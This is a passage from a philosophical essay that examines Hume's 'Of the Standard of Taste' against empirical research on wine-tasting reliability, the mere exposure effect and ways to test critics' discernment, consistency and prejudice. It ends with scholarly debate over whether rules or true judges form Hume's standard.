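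The case for irony is weaker. Hume's changes to Cervantes make the story fit his stated purpose of defining delicacy and connecting it with disagreement about taste, so no hidden motive is needed to explain them. MacLachlan takes the word "avowed" and the lack of a physical counterpart to the key as hints of irony, but he finds signs elsewhere in the essay perhaps more convincing. One such sign is that Hume first asks the critic to forget his own circumstances, but later says that readers try in vain to shed their natural preferences.

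### If nobody had emptied the cask

Hume adds that the kinsmen would have been just as delicate if nobody had ever emptied the hogshead, but their delicacy would have been harder to prove "to the conviction of every by-stander". In the same way, he says, some people would still have better taste than others if nobody had ever worked out a rule of art or acknowledged a model of good writing. But it would have been difficult to silence a bad critic, who could have kept insisting on his own sentiment.

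The key is therefore evidence of delicacy, not what delicacy consists in. Windsor similarly holds that being able to cite a rule helps a critic justify a verdict but does not make the verdict better. Hume can draw this distinction for the wine because there was leather in the cask whether or not anyone looked. For poems, there must also be something the delicate reader gets right even when nobody can produce a rule. Since Hume does not think beauty is in the poem, this can only be that certain qualities are naturally fitted to please or displease people. If they are not, the analogy between an undiscovered rule and an undiscovered key fails.

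The bystanders' position would also have been worse than Hume suggests. They would have heard two supposed experts name different faults in the same wine, and could reasonably have taken this as a sign that both were making it up. Even finding the key showed only that the kinsmen were right once. A man who complained of leather in every cask would have been right about this one, although it is less likely that two men would name both materials by luck. A sceptical bystander could have tested the kinsmen further without emptying any casks. He could have hung keys in some casks and not in others, then poured unmarked cups and asked the kinsmen which came from the casks with keys, much as experimenters now test professional tasters.

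## Testing discrimination and consistency in real tasters

Experimenters usually run the bystander's test as a triangle test. The taster gets three glasses, two with the same wine and one with a different wine, and has to pick the odd one out. The taster doesn't have to describe the wines or say which is better, and the experimenter knows the right answer because she poured them. She can therefore test one part of delicacy without anyone knowing which wine is good.

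A taster who notices nothing will still be right a third of the time, so one correct answer means little. Over twelve rounds, the chance of getting exactly k right by guessing is

C(12, k) × (1/3)^k × (2/3)^(12−k)

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of twelve. For eight correct answers this comes to about 1.5%. Adding the chances of nine, ten, eleven and twelve gives 1.9%. A guesser gets seven or more right about 6.6% of the time, so an experimenter who wants fewer than one guesser in twenty to pass should ask for eight.

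People with some real ability can easily fail that standard. A taster who detects the difference in half of the rounds and guesses in the rest will be right two-thirds of the time on average, but she has only about a 63% chance of getting at least eight of twelve rounds right. Failing a short triangle test is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks delicacy.

Sancho's kinsmen also named what they tasted, which is harder than picking out a glass. Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001) note in *The Color of Odors* that people are very good at detecting smells and telling them apart but bad at naming them. They cite an experiment in which trained people could match single smells almost perfectly but could identify no more than three or four in a mixture. By Hume's strict definition, then, probably nobody has a delicate nose, so it makes more sense to treat delicacy as a matter of degree.

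### The same wine several times

Noticing small differences is of little use to a critic whose reactions to the same wine change from one glass to the next. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) measured how consistently expert judges scored identical samples. Between 2005 and 2008, each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines in which the organisers had hidden three samples from the same bottle. Hodgson tested between 65 and 70 judges a year. About 10% of them kept their scores for the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The rest fell in between.

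Hume could blame some of the judges' inconsistency on the tasting conditions. He wanted a critic to have a calm mind and to return to a work several times, and someone tasting thirty wines in a row has neither advantage. Hodgson's results may therefore reflect the competitions more than the judges' palates. But anyone looking for true judges has to look at the verdicts critics actually give, and many of those come from tastings like these.

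Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about those they liked. That fits the story of the cask, where the kinsmen earned their reputation by detecting faults. Critics who can reliably reject a bad wine may be easier to find than critics who can reliably rank good ones.

In a follow-up, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (2009), Hodgson proposed that an expert should score at least 0.7 on Cohen's weighted kappa. This compares how often a judge agrees with himself with how often he would do so by chance, and counts bigger disagreements more heavily. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fewer than 30% of the judges reached 0.7 in Hodgson's own study, and the same was true in a separate study by Gawel and Godden. The 0.7 threshold is a choice, and a lower one would admit more judges.

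*Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* describes a similar test that can be made more or less lenient by changing how far apart two awards can be and still count as similar. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many who failed had vast professional experience, so a long career in wine is a poor substitute for testing.

### White wine dyed red

Both of those studies concern scores. Morrot and colleagues looked at what tasters say they smell, using 54 undergraduates studying winemaking at Bordeaux. In the first session, each student compared a white Bordeaux with a red one, listed words for their smells and marked which wine had each smell more strongly. A week later, the students got their own lists back in alphabetical order, with two more glasses. One held the same white wine, and the other held that white wine dyed red with a grape pigment.

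The students mostly described the dyed wine with the words they had used for the red, such as blackcurrant, raspberry and cherry, and avoided the words they had used for the white. The color evidently affected what they reported smelling.

People often retell Morrot and colleagues' dyed-wine experiment as a story about experts who could not tell red wine from white. Russo's *Visual cues can be deceptive* (2024), for instance, calls the 54 undergraduates "professionals". The students had to decide which of two glasses smelled more of raspberry, not whether the wine was red or white, or whether it was any good. Morrot and colleagues mention no option of answering "neither", so a student who smelled no difference had to choose somehow, and colour was a sensible clue. Some students may really have smelled raspberry, but the experiment can't show how many did and how many relied on colour only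 because they had to choose.

Some people could probably detect the dye slightly. To check that it had no smell, the experimenters gave 50 other people six triangle tests each, in opaque glasses under red light. The participants got 120 out of 300 right, which Morrot and colleagues treat as no significant difference, but people who were guessing would average 100 and reach 120 only about 1% of the time. Slight detection by some people doesn't explain the main result, since a dye that most people can't detect at all is unlikely to have made white wine smell of cherries to them.

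Morrot and colleagues have better evidence about professionals from some 15,000 tasting notes, most of them by wine journalists. The writers described white wines mainly by naming pale or yellow things, like honey and lemon, and red wines mainly by naming red or dark things, like raspberries and tobacco. *Influence of Colour on Perception of Wine Aroma* reports Brochet's explanation that a wine's colour may call up a ready-made description of a typical red or white, so that a taster "smells" something that isn't there.

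Smell still contributes something. In other trials by Morrot and colleagues, people who could not see a wine correctly identified it as red or white about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *The odor of colors* starts from the hypothesis that drinkers have stable ideas of how red, white and rosé wines smell, and can sort the wines without seeing them. A taster might therefore do well with opaque glasses and badly with clear ones. Sancho's kinsmen had to resist a similar misleading cue, the wine's reputation. A blind triangle test removes such cues, so it can't show whether a critic resists them.

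### Do trained drinkers like different wines?

None of the evidence so far shows that noticing more leads a person to like better things. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) comes closer to testing this. At 17 tastings in the United States, 506 volunteers gave 6,175 ratings to 523 wines costing from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the people serving knew which wine was which. Each taster rated a wine as bad, okay, good or great before the group discussed it.

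People without wine training liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. About 12% of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course, and they liked expensive wines more. If one wine cost ten times as much as another, the model predicted that untrained drinkers would rate it four points lower on a 100-point scale, and trained drinkers seven points higher. The difference between the groups was unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that trained drinkers prefer expensive wine, since that result was significant only at the 10% level. Price and training together explained about half of one percent of the variation in ratings, so they do little to predict whether a particular person will enjoy a particular wine.

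Trained drinkers' preference for expensive wines may not show that training gives people better taste, because price isn't an independent measure of quality. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study which found that good ratings from the critic Robert Parker raise the price of Bordeaux. If experts' approval makes wines expensive, the preference may only show that trained drinkers agree with other experts, and treating it as evidence of better taste would be circular.

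The tastings also don't show why the groups differ. Goldstein and colleagues ask whether the trained drinkers acquired their taste or already had an unusual ability that drew them to wine. They might also have learned to recognise the style of an expensive wine and to think well of it. Nobody checked whether the trained drinkers could taste differences that the others missed. An untrained drinker might be like Carl in the earlier example, who doesn't notice the leather, or like Ben, who notices it and enjoys it.

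To separate Carl from Ben, an experimenter has to test discrimination and liking in the same people. R. L. Weil did this in experiments that Goldstein and colleagues describe. His tasters took triangle tests with two vintages of the same wine, one that Parker rated good and one he rated bad, or with a producer's reserve and regular bottlings. They correctly picked the odd glass 41% of the time for the vintages and 40% for the bottlings. Of those who did, only about half preferred the supposedly better wine.

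Most of the successful tasters were probably guessing, so Weil's result is only weak evidence against the view that discernment leads people to the better wine. If 10 people in 100 can taste the difference and the other 90 guess, then 30 of the guessers will be right, giving the 40 correct answers that Weil found. Even if all 10 who could taste the difference preferred the reserve, and the lucky guessers split evenly, only 25 of the 40 would prefer it. Weil could have learned more by testing each taster many times and asking only those who passed which wine they liked.

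### An index of expertise

Hodgson's hidden samples test consistency and the triangle test measures discrimination, but a judge needs both. A man who gives every wine a silver medal is perfectly consistent. David Weiss and James Shanteau combined the two in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), which introduces the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS. It is a ratio:

CWS = how much a judge's scores vary between different items ÷ how much they vary when the judge scores the same item again

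Suppose that Dora, Emil and Fay each taste three wines twice, scoring the wine out of 20 each time, without knowing that any wine is a repeat.

| Judge | Wine A | Wine B | Wine C | Variation between wines | Variation on the same wine | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 8, 10 | 12, 14 | 16, 18 | 32 | 2 | 16 |
| Emil | 8, 14 | 10, 16 | 18, 12 | 8 | 18 | 0.44 |
| Fay | 17, 18 | 12, 13 | 7, 8 | 50 | 0.5 | 100 |

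Dora's average scores for the three wines are 9, 13 and 17, and her overall average is 13. The differences from 13 are −4, 0 and 4, and their squares add up to 32. Multiplying by two, because she tasted each wine twice, and dividing by two, one less than the number of wines, leaves 32. Each of her six scores is one point from her average for that wine, so the squares of these differences add up to 6. Dividing by three, one for each pair of scores, gives 2. Her CWS is 32 ÷ 2 = 16.

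Emil's averages are 11, 13 and 15, so he ranks the wines in the same order as Dora. But he gave wine A 8 points on one occasion and 14 on another. His scores for the same wine vary more than his averages vary between wines, and his ratio is below 1. Someone who saw only one of his scores for each wine could easily get the order wrong.

Fay has by far the highest ratio because she gives more points to darker wines, which she can do without tasting them. An experimenter could detect this by using opaque glasses, or by adding the dye used in Bordeaux and checking whether her scores follow the colour. This would work only because the experimenter had already decided that colour should not count. Critics who disagree about what counts, as Smith and Jones did over contradictions in a poem, could not agree on which judges had failed the experiment.

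A fourth hypothetical judge, Gus, gives scores that are always 26 minus Dora's. He gives wine A 18 and 16, wine B 14 and 12, and wine C 10 and 8. Gus loves what Dora dislikes, but his CWS is also exactly 16, so judges with opposite tastes can have the same high ratio.

Weiss and Shanteau call discrimination and consistency necessary characteristics of expertise, which allows that a judge could have both and still be wrong. It is also unclear how well the CWS index picks out experienced people. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the danger in various weather scenarios. The three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flight experience. Perhaps the index fails to measure what pilots learn from flying, or perhaps flying doesn't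 make people better at rating these scenarios. Deciding between these explanations would require another way to tell who judges the weather well. Accident records might help with pilots, but wine critics have no equivalent.

### Supertasters

Supertasters have more taste buds than usual and find some foods bitter that other people do not. A supertaster could pass a triangle test with a dose of bitterness too small for others to notice, so she seems to have more delicacy, as Hume defines it, than everyone else, at least for bitterness. If more acuity always made a better judge, supertasters would be the best food critics.

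But suppose she reviews restaurants and keeps complaining that the chicory is too bitter. Her readers order it and find it delicious. She hasn't imagined the bitterness, and she may be consistent about it. It would still be odd to say the dish is worse than her readers think when most of them can't taste the bitterness.

Hume's essay suggests two different standards for a good taster. His definition of delicacy favours the person who misses least, while his comparison with colour makes the healthy eye in daylight the standard, and a healthy eye is an ordinary one. Both standards rule out a man with a fever, who tastes less accurately than other people and also differs from what is normal. They conflict over the supertaster, who is more sensitive than normal. Hume doesn't say whether someone with a very delicate palate sets the standard for everyone else.

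She could learn to allow for her own sensitivity. With practice, she might work out how bitter a dish will seem to other people, and use her extra acuity to tell the cook exactly where the bitterness comes from. That would make her a useful critic, but she would be predicting her readers' pleasure and setting aside her own. This is awkward for a true judge, since Hume's standard is what the judges themselves feel.

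Experimenters could also test the feeling that Hume includes in delicacy. They could give Anna twelve pairs of glasses, with a trace of leather in one glass of each pair, and ask which she prefers. If she chose the clean glass at least ten times, that would be good evidence that her enjoyment responds to traces of leather, since a person choosing at random would do so only about 1.9% of the time. Ben would provide equally good evidence by choosing the glass with leather as often. Tests like these can show that a taster notices small differences and consistently responds to them with feeling but, like the key, they can't establish whose response is better.

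Delicacy in literature is harder to test this way. An experimenter could give a reader three copies of a poem, one with a single word changed. But anyone can find the changed word by comparing the copies letter by letter, and a reader with no feeling for poetry might do it fastest.

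## Checking practice, comparison, good sense and freedom from prejudice

Windsor credits Peter Jones with the point that practice and comparison are procedures for improving taste, not traits of a person. Hume may have seen this himself, since he mentions only good sense, a delicate imagination and freedom from prejudice when he asks whether a particular person is qualified. Procedures are easier to check than traits. Even an examiner who can't test a critic's delicacy can use her notebooks, library loans and old reviews to find out whether she knows Italian epic, without having to know whether any of those epics are good.

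The records can't show that the procedure worked, though. Some people play the piano badly after ten years of lessons.

### What practice and comparison are for

A newcomer to an art may know that he likes a piece of music, but he can't tell which parts please him or how much. Hume thinks that practice makes the newcomer's feeling "more exact and nice", where "nice" has its old sense of precise. Hume also thinks that some florid, superficial works please people at first but soon lose their appeal, so a critic can correct her first impression by going back to a work.

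Comparison keeps people from taking the best thing they know for the best there is, and Windsor argues that critics need to compare bad works as well as good ones. Hume writes of comparing degrees of "excellence", but Windsor takes this to mean artistic value in general, which even a vulgar ballad has a little of. If critics compared only good works, they would learn how much to praise a good poem but not how much to blame a bad one. Windsor allows that a beginner may do well to follow established critics, but she can't become a true judge by looking only at works they have already praised.

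An examiner can therefore check comparison without a list of masterpieces. Suppose one poem in a hundred is first-rate, and nobody knows which. If a critic reads 300 poems at random, the chance that she misses every first-rate one is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance that she misses every poem in the worst hundredth is the same. The examiner only has to count the poems and check that they were chosen at random.

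Critics read what publishers print and teachers assign, so earlier critics have usually helped decide what new ones will compare. The examiner would also have to check each art separately, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, becoming a good judge of epic poetry does not help anyone judge architecture. Hume knew that unfamiliarity can be hard to overcome, and wrote in another essay that nobody will ever persuade a man unused to Italian music that a Scotch tune isn't better.

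### Does practice improve taste or only breed liking?

People often come to like things just because they have seen them before, even when they don't remember seeing them. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. If this effect explains why practised critics admire the works they know, then practice biases them, and an examiner who counts the poems a critic has read is measuring how strong that bias is likely to be.

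Cutting (2003) looked for the effect in 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures. One picture in each pair came from the collection of the painter Gustave Caillebotte, and the other was a picture of a similar subject by the same artist from about the same period. To estimate how often people might have come across each picture, Cutting and an assistant went through perhaps 6,000 books in Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions. A few of the pictures appeared only twice, while Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times.

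He then showed the pairs to 166 Cornell students for about eight seconds each and asked which picture they liked better. They chose the one that had been reproduced more often 59% of the time, although they claimed to recognise fewer than 3% of the pictures. The preference was stronger when the difference in the number of reproductions was larger. Students who had taken an art history course had the same 59% preference for the more reproduced picture.

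Perhaps books reproduce the better pictures, and the students noticed which ones were better. Cutting says he doesn't believe this "for a moment". He showed 24 of the pairs to 63 children aged six to nine, who chose the more common picture 51.2% of the time, which is no clear preference. They seemed to prefer brighter colours. He thinks the children lacked the adults' years of exposure. But Hume would predict the same result, because children that young have had little practice at judging paintings.

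Cutting's classroom experiment is better evidence, because he controlled what people saw. At the start of 21 lectures, he showed another class pictures from 51 of the pairs, the rarer picture of each pair four times and the more common one once. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) report that merely seeing the paintings made people like them more. The paintings stayed the same, so their quality can't explain the change.

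Hume could reply that these students weren't practising. He wants a critic to look at a work in different lights, "with attention and deliberation", and the students only looked briefly before a lecture. But nobody can practise without seeing the works, so even a careful critic will come to like them somewhat through exposure, in addition to whatever else she learns.

Hume claims that practice makes feelings more exact, which is different from making them more favorable. The CWS index of discrimination and consistency can separate the two effects only if the judge is equally exposed to everything being judged. If Dora, from the earlier example, gets used to all three of her wines and gives each two more points, her CWS stays at 16. If she drinks only the third wine often, and only its scores rise by two, her CWS goes up to about 25. She now looks like a better judge, although she tastes nothing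 she missed before. The same problem arises with a critic who has seen some paintings hundreds of times and others twice.

All of Cutting's pictures were by admired painters, so his results leave open whether people would grow fond of anything they saw often enough. Meskin and colleagues tested this with landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais, whom they counted as good, and the popular American painter Thomas Kinkade, whom they counted as bad. According to *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* (2013), an announcement from the University of Leeds, two groups of participants finished by rating how much they liked each of the images. People liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them more. Matthew Kieran, one of the four researchers, also told the University of Leeds that people liked Millais's more. The fall for the bad paintings is the safer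 result, because it is the only one that he and his colleagues claim in the introduction to their paper.

The fall counts against the view that exposure always increases liking, and it fits Hume's remark about florid works that pall. It is less clear whether the paintings' quality caused it. Margaret Moore, another of the researchers, teaches the experiment alongside Hume's essay, and The Daily Beacon quotes her asking how anyone knows that this is bad art. She points out that people responded differently to these paintings than to the Monets, and says that quality is one reason. Her guess is reasonable, but a sceptic about taste will ask how she could tell that the paintings were bad before anyone responded to them.

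The researchers' choice of paintings strengthens this worry. In a 2013 post for Oxford University Press's blog, Meskin and colleagues explain that they considered using another painter's work as an example of bad art but dropped it because the paintings grew on them. They reasoned that they should have started to like the paintings less if the work was bad by their criteria. Perhaps they were right about that painter. But if researchers remove from the "bad" group whatever improves on repeated viewing, they can't use the group to show that bad art gets worse on repeated viewing, although they can still show that students tire of Kinkade.

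The fall in liking could also be explained without appealing to the paintings' quality. In *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, Mrkva and Van Boven showed people some things nine times and others three times, once or never. Exposure increased liking, but it also made people's evaluations more extreme. Cutting mentions an older experiment in which exposure raised or lowered liking depending on whether people's first response was favourable. So participants who found Kinkade's paintings slightly sickly at first may have found them more so after repeated viewing. Practice that worked this way would make a critic's judgments more extreme but no better. However, Meskin and colleagues argue that their paintings were not "negative" in the sense psychologists usually mean, and the explanation fails if people liked the Kinkades at first. The best evidence for Hume would be a painting that most people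 like at first sight and dislike by the tenth viewing.

Neither experiment measured whether people noticed more after practice, which is what Hume mainly claims. An examiner could test that, for instance by asking listeners to pick out a wrong note in a quartet before and after a year of concerts. Without such a test, a long reading list shows only that a critic has had the chance to improve.

### Good sense and the purpose of a work

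Hume says that a reader without the good sense to keep all the parts of a work in mind will miss beauties as well as faults. Good sense also lets a reader notice whether the characters think and act as people like them would. Hume says this reasoning is not taste, but he thinks a critic often needs a good deal of it before he can feel the right thing.

A long description of a garden in a detective novel may turn out to contain the vital clue. A critic who calls the description padding has misjudged it, because he didn't consider its purpose in the novel as a whole. An examiner could give critics the book without its last chapter and ask which scenes the solution will depend on, or cut a scene and ask what no longer makes sense. She could mark their answers without an opinion on whether the novel is good.

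A critic needs to know what a novel is for. A reader who takes a parody for a serious romance will find many faults in it, and the author's letters may be enough to show that he has mistaken its purpose. But critics who agree on a work's purpose and on how its parts fit together can still disagree about how much a fault matters, as readers of Ariosto may.

Hume also makes the bolder claim that a man of sense who has experience of an art can almost always judge its beauty. If that were true, an examiner would not need to test for delicacy. She could just test people's intelligence and count the poems they have read. But she could confirm the claim only by first finding some good judges another way, and Kivy's delicacy of passion faced the same difficulty. The wine tasters who failed tests of consistency despite vast experience also give some reason to doubt the claim, assuming at least some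 of them had good sense.

### Prejudice and the audience's point of view

Hume asks an unprejudiced critic to forget his friendships and rivalries. Windsor mentions Giovanni Baglione, who wrote a biography of his rival Caravaggio, as someone who may have failed to do this. Historians often blame Baglione's personal attacks for Caravaggio's loss of reputation. Hume thinks people can be this detached. He observes elsewhere that we can find an enemy city's fortifications beautiful because they are strong, even while wishing them destroyed.

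Prejudice for or against an author is easy to test for. An examiner can send a critic similar poems under a friend's name, a rival's name and no name, and swap the names around for other critics. If the verdicts change with the names, the critics are prejudiced, however good or bad the poems are.

But Hume also wants the critic to take up the point of view of the audience the artist made the work for. An orator who faces a hostile crowd has to spend time winning it over. A reader centuries later who doesn't know about the hostility will find the opening slow and grovelling. So a critic who judges a work without taking up its audience's point of view is not free from prejudice in Hume's sense. A blind test that hides who wrote a speech and when can therefore do harm, because the critic can't work out who was listening. The examiner should hide the author's name but describe the audience.

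She can easily check whether a critic knows what an ancient audience believed, but it is harder to check whether he can imagine being part of that audience, which Hume says takes "a proper violence on his imagination". She might give two groups of critics the same speech, tell one group that the crowd was friendly and the other that it was hostile, and see whether their opinions of the opening differ. Even this test doesn't require her to know whether the speech is good.

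### Hume's moral exception

Hume has just told critics to put themselves in the audience's place, but he then makes an exception that nearly cancels this rule. He says that critics should put up with innocent old customs, such as princesses fetching water from the spring, just as nobody throws out a family portrait because of the ruff. But he counts it as a real fault in a poem if the poet describes vicious conduct without marking it as wrong. He thinks Homer's poems are worse for their heroes' lack of humanity. "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments", he writes. Homer's first audience presumably entered into them without difficulty, so a critic who took that audience's place would do so too.

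The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why Hume can't keep morality out of criticism. He thinks people respond morally to any human action they see or imagine, and knowing that a story is fiction weakens the response without removing it. This explains Hume's "I cannot", but not why the attempt would be improper.

Winegar (2011), in *Good Sense, Art, and Morality in Hume's 'Of the Standard of Taste'*, thinks it unlikely that Hume was afraid of corrupting himself, as some readers suppose, because Hume held that only long habit changes a person's moral feelings, and an afternoon of reading Homer is too short to do that. Winegar also rejects Michelle Mason's 2001 defence of Hume. On his account, Mason argues that a critic who has shown enough imagination to enter into foreign customs should not count as prejudiced when she holds on to her moral standard. Winegar replies that overcoming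 some prejudices doesn't excuse the others. Nor does it help the defence that a modern reader can't be blamed for recoiling from Homer's heroes, since a colour-blind man isn't to blame for his eyesight either, but he is still unqualified to judge colours. Hume could have concluded that only ancient Greeks were qualified to judge the *Iliad*.

Winegar's own solution relies on good sense, which Hume says keeps prejudice in check. Hume describes the prejudiced critic as obstinate and rash. Someone who dismisses a play because its kings cook their own dinners is being rash, since no standard condemns this. Someone who condemns cruelty in a poem does have a standard, so she isn't being rash. If she put that standard aside to enjoy the poem, she would give up the good sense that a true judge needs. Winegar adds that a sensible reader will find a poem in praise of murder unconvincing, much as she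 would an absurd plot.

This makes Hume consistent, but it leaves an examiner worse off, because she now has to know whether the critic's moral standard is correct. Hume says that a man who is confident of his standard is right to keep it, yet confident people are often wrong. The difficulty arises with Hume's own complaint that religious bigotry has disfigured two fine French tragedies, *Polyeucte* and *Athalie*. In *Athalie*, a priest is horrified to find his wife talking to a priest of Baal, and asks whether she isn't afraid that the earth will open and swallow them both. Hume reports that Paris applauds such speeches and London doesn't care for them. A Parisian could answer that Hume is "full of the manners of his own age and country", which is how Hume describes a prejudiced critic. The examiner must decide how bad the priest's zeal is before she can tell whether Hume is showing good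 sense or prejudice.

So she can check for this mark without knowing which art is good, but she sometimes needs to know which morals are good. Kivy's regress of value judgments then recurs, this time about ethics. She could limit the problem by asking critics to judge a play's morality separately from everything else. Critics in Paris and London might then agree about the verse in *Athalie*. Hume, however, wants a single verdict that includes the moral response.

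### Who can afford to be a true judge?

Reading 300 novels twice, at ten hours a reading, takes a critic 6,000 hours, or two hours every evening for more than eight years, and that covers only novels. In Hume's day few people had the time, the books and the education for this, and most of those who did were men. Richard Shusterman and Carolyn Korsmeyer object that the marks describe a leisured class of men. Shusterman's 1989 article is subtitled "Social Privilege as Nature in the Aesthetic Theories of Hume and Kant". Windsor refers to it when he observes that Hume speaks of universal beauty but takes his masterpieces from a narrow Western, classical range. Hume's wording adds to the problem, since the person he imagines admiring the coarsest painting is "a peasant or Indian".

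Hume can reasonably reply that a skill is still a skill even if some people have less opportunity to acquire it. In a medieval village where only the priest could read, the other villagers had to guess what a charter said. This was unfair to them, and a reason to teach them to read, but it did not make their guesses as good as the priest's reading. Similarly, Hume's peasant lacks paintings to compare, and Hume's remark doesn't imply that the peasant would judge badly if he had them.

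The reply is weaker for taste than for reading, because a villager who learned to read could check the charter to see whether the priest had told the truth, but nobody can check the leisured critics' verdicts this way. If practice mainly makes people fond of what they have often seen, people who grew up with the same pictures will agree about them, and their agreement shows only which pictures they grew up with. The social objection is therefore as strong as the evidence for mere exposure, and to answer it Hume needs evidence that practice improves discernment.

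Hume's own mark of comparison also counts against him. The Indian he mentions might have known a great deal about arts Hume had never seen, and Hume would have been as unqualified to judge those as the peasant was to judge paintings. An examiner could give people from very different backgrounds the same course of practice in an art new to all of them. If their verdicts drew closer together, and they did not simply prefer the works they had seen most often, she would have some reason to think that practice had taught them something.

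### Courage, imagination and feeling

An examiner would also need tests for the marks others have proposed adding to Hume's five. To test for the courage that Durà-Vilà wants, she could ask critics to rate a work privately, tell them that their colleagues despise it, and ask them to rate it again in public. A critic who lowers her rating may be timid, though she may also have taken the others' opinion as evidence. Someone who only wants the critics' honest verdicts can use a secret ballot instead of requiring courage. But a neglected work needs a critic who will defend it publicly, because otherwise nobody else will look at it again.

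The examiner could test for the imaginative fluency that Ross and Guyer propose by asking how many ways a reader can interpret an ambiguous scene, but some of his interpretations may be silly, and counting them won't show which. Emotional responsiveness, their other addition, is even harder to test. A man who cries at every film is very responsive but would be a poor critic. He would have to cry at the right films, and to test for that, the examiner would need to know which films deserve it.

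Longer lists of marks also leave fewer judges. If one person in five had each mark, and the marks were independent, one person in 3,125 would have all five of Hume's, and one in 390,625 would have the three additions as well. Hume thinks that sense and taste usually go together, so the true proportions would be higher, but anyone who needs several judges for a joint verdict still has a reason to keep the list short.

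## Using long-admired works as an independent reference

None of these tests can settle whether Anna or Ben responds better to the leather. Hume's reference for this is "those models and principles" that the agreement of nations and ages has established. He says that appealing to them is the best way to find out whether someone has a delicate taste. Windsor bases his answer to the circularity charge on this remark.

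### From old works to new judges

Windsor's solution has four steps:

1. Find works that people have admired across many ages and nations.
2. Observe which qualities please or displease people when they are strong and unmixed, and state these observations as rules of art.
3. Use the rules to find people who notice and respond to the same qualities when they are faint or mixed with others.
4. Let those people, if they also have Hume's other marks, judge works that have not yet had time to prove themselves.

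Each step depends only on the ones before it. Similarly, a thermometer maker marks where the mercury stands in melting ice and in boiling water, and can then measure the temperature of a bath. Her reasoning would be circular only if she had used the same thermometer to decide whether the ice was melting.

Masterpieces alone would not be enough to identify the true judges, since both camps in the two-camp example would probably like Homer. For this reason, Windsor thinks Hume needs the rules, and he is dissatisfied with Jerrold Levinson's description of true judges as those who appreciate masterworks most fully.

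Windsor illustrates the third step with two visitors to the National Gallery in London. One thinks *The Supper at Emmaus* (1601) is the better Caravaggio, and the other prefers *Salome Receives the Head of John the Baptist* (1609–10). The second visitor points out the disciple's oversized hand in the *Supper*, which the first admits he hadn't noticed. One such incident proves little, but if the second visitor keeps pointing out details the first has missed, Windsor thinks the first should concede that the other has the more delicate taste.

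He could concede this and still prefer the *Supper*, since one badly drawn hand does little to settle how good a painting is. The second visitor might also have read about the hand in a catalogue. A fairer test would use pictures that neither visitor had seen or read about.

Hume's remark that rules come from qualities presented "singly and in a high degree" suggests a stricter test, which would also work for poems. An examiner could take a passage that readers have admired for centuries and make five copies, damaging the rhythm badly in the first and only slightly in the last. If nearly everyone prefers the original to the worst copy, that establishes that the damage is a fault, without any panel of judges. The examiner can then see which critics still prefer the original to the least damaged copy. She should choose a passage that the critics don't know by heart. This test has the same weakness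 as the soaked strap test, because roughness that ruins a poem in large amounts may improve it in small ones.

Carroll asked why anyone needs judges if there is an independent test of works. The obvious answer is that nobody can wait two thousand years to find out whether a new poem is good. Windsor adds that a set of exemplary works is not itself a measure of anything else.

### Why Hume seems to have two standards

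Windsor's solution also helps with the old puzzle of why Hume starts with rules but ends with the verdict of true judges. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, looks for the significance of this contrast partly in its historical background, including the rapid spread of Aristotle's *Poetics* in the sixteenth century. Most commentators have emphasised one standard and said little about the other.

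Wieand treats the rules as the real standard because he thinks true judges can be wrong. He argues that Hume would not ask for a *joint* verdict unless true judges sometimes disagreed, and that when they disagree, some must be mistaken.

Shelley (1994), in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, accepts that true judges sometimes disagree but denies that one of them must then be wrong. Suppose Smith and Jones disagree about a poem and a true judge sides with Smith. Jones may not be at fault, because the judge may share Smith's temperament, as one lover of Ovid shares another's. That explanation becomes harder to believe as more judges side with Smith. On Shelley's account, Hume asks for several judges in order to rule out an innocent difference of taste, not to guard against mistakes.

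Shelley concludes that Hume prefers the rules but has more confidence in the judges. A rule is more powerful because it can settle every dispute about the quality it mentions, while a verdict settles only disputes about one work. Someone can also resist a verdict by hoping that some true judge, perhaps one not yet born, will take their side. But Hume only outlines how to find the rules, and he describes the five marks of a judge in detail.

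Windsor thinks Shelley has this backwards. If people can identify the judges only by the rules, they can't reasonably trust the judges more than the rules. According to Windsor, Hume still prefers verdicts to rules because a rule covers one feature at a time, while a judge can weigh all of a work's features and compare it with other works. Windsor's reading can explain why Hume spends most of the essay on judges, whom he would hardly have needed if the rules were the standard.

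Timothy Costelloe sides with the rules in his 2007 book *Aesthetics and Morals in the Philosophy of David Hume*, relying on the distinction in Hume's *Treatise* between the "first" and "second influence" of general rules. The first influence is our habit of hastily extending what we have seen to anything similar, and the second is the reflection that corrects this habit. For example, a critic who has seen several plays fail by mixing comedy with tragedy may condemn every such mixture. If he reads Ariosto and gives up the rule, he is relying on a better one, that whatever pleases cannot be a fault.

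*Hume's Aesthetic Standard* (Galgut, 2012) compares Hume's critics to judges in certain common-law traditions. Windsor reports Galgut's view that the standard includes both the rules and the verdicts, because the rules consist largely of true judges' verdicts. He objects that this makes the account circular again, since we cannot use the rules to identify the judges if the judges also make them.

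That would be true of a single generation of critics. But critics could work like common-law judges, who follow earlier decisions and whose own decisions guide later judges. People in 1750 might have used rules drawn from Homer to choose critics, who then praised a new poem. By 1950 that poem could have become an admired model, and people could have drawn rules from it to choose the next critics. No generation would have vouched for itself, so Galgut's view can survive Windsor's objection. However, later critics may inherit a mistake made in 1750 as a rule.

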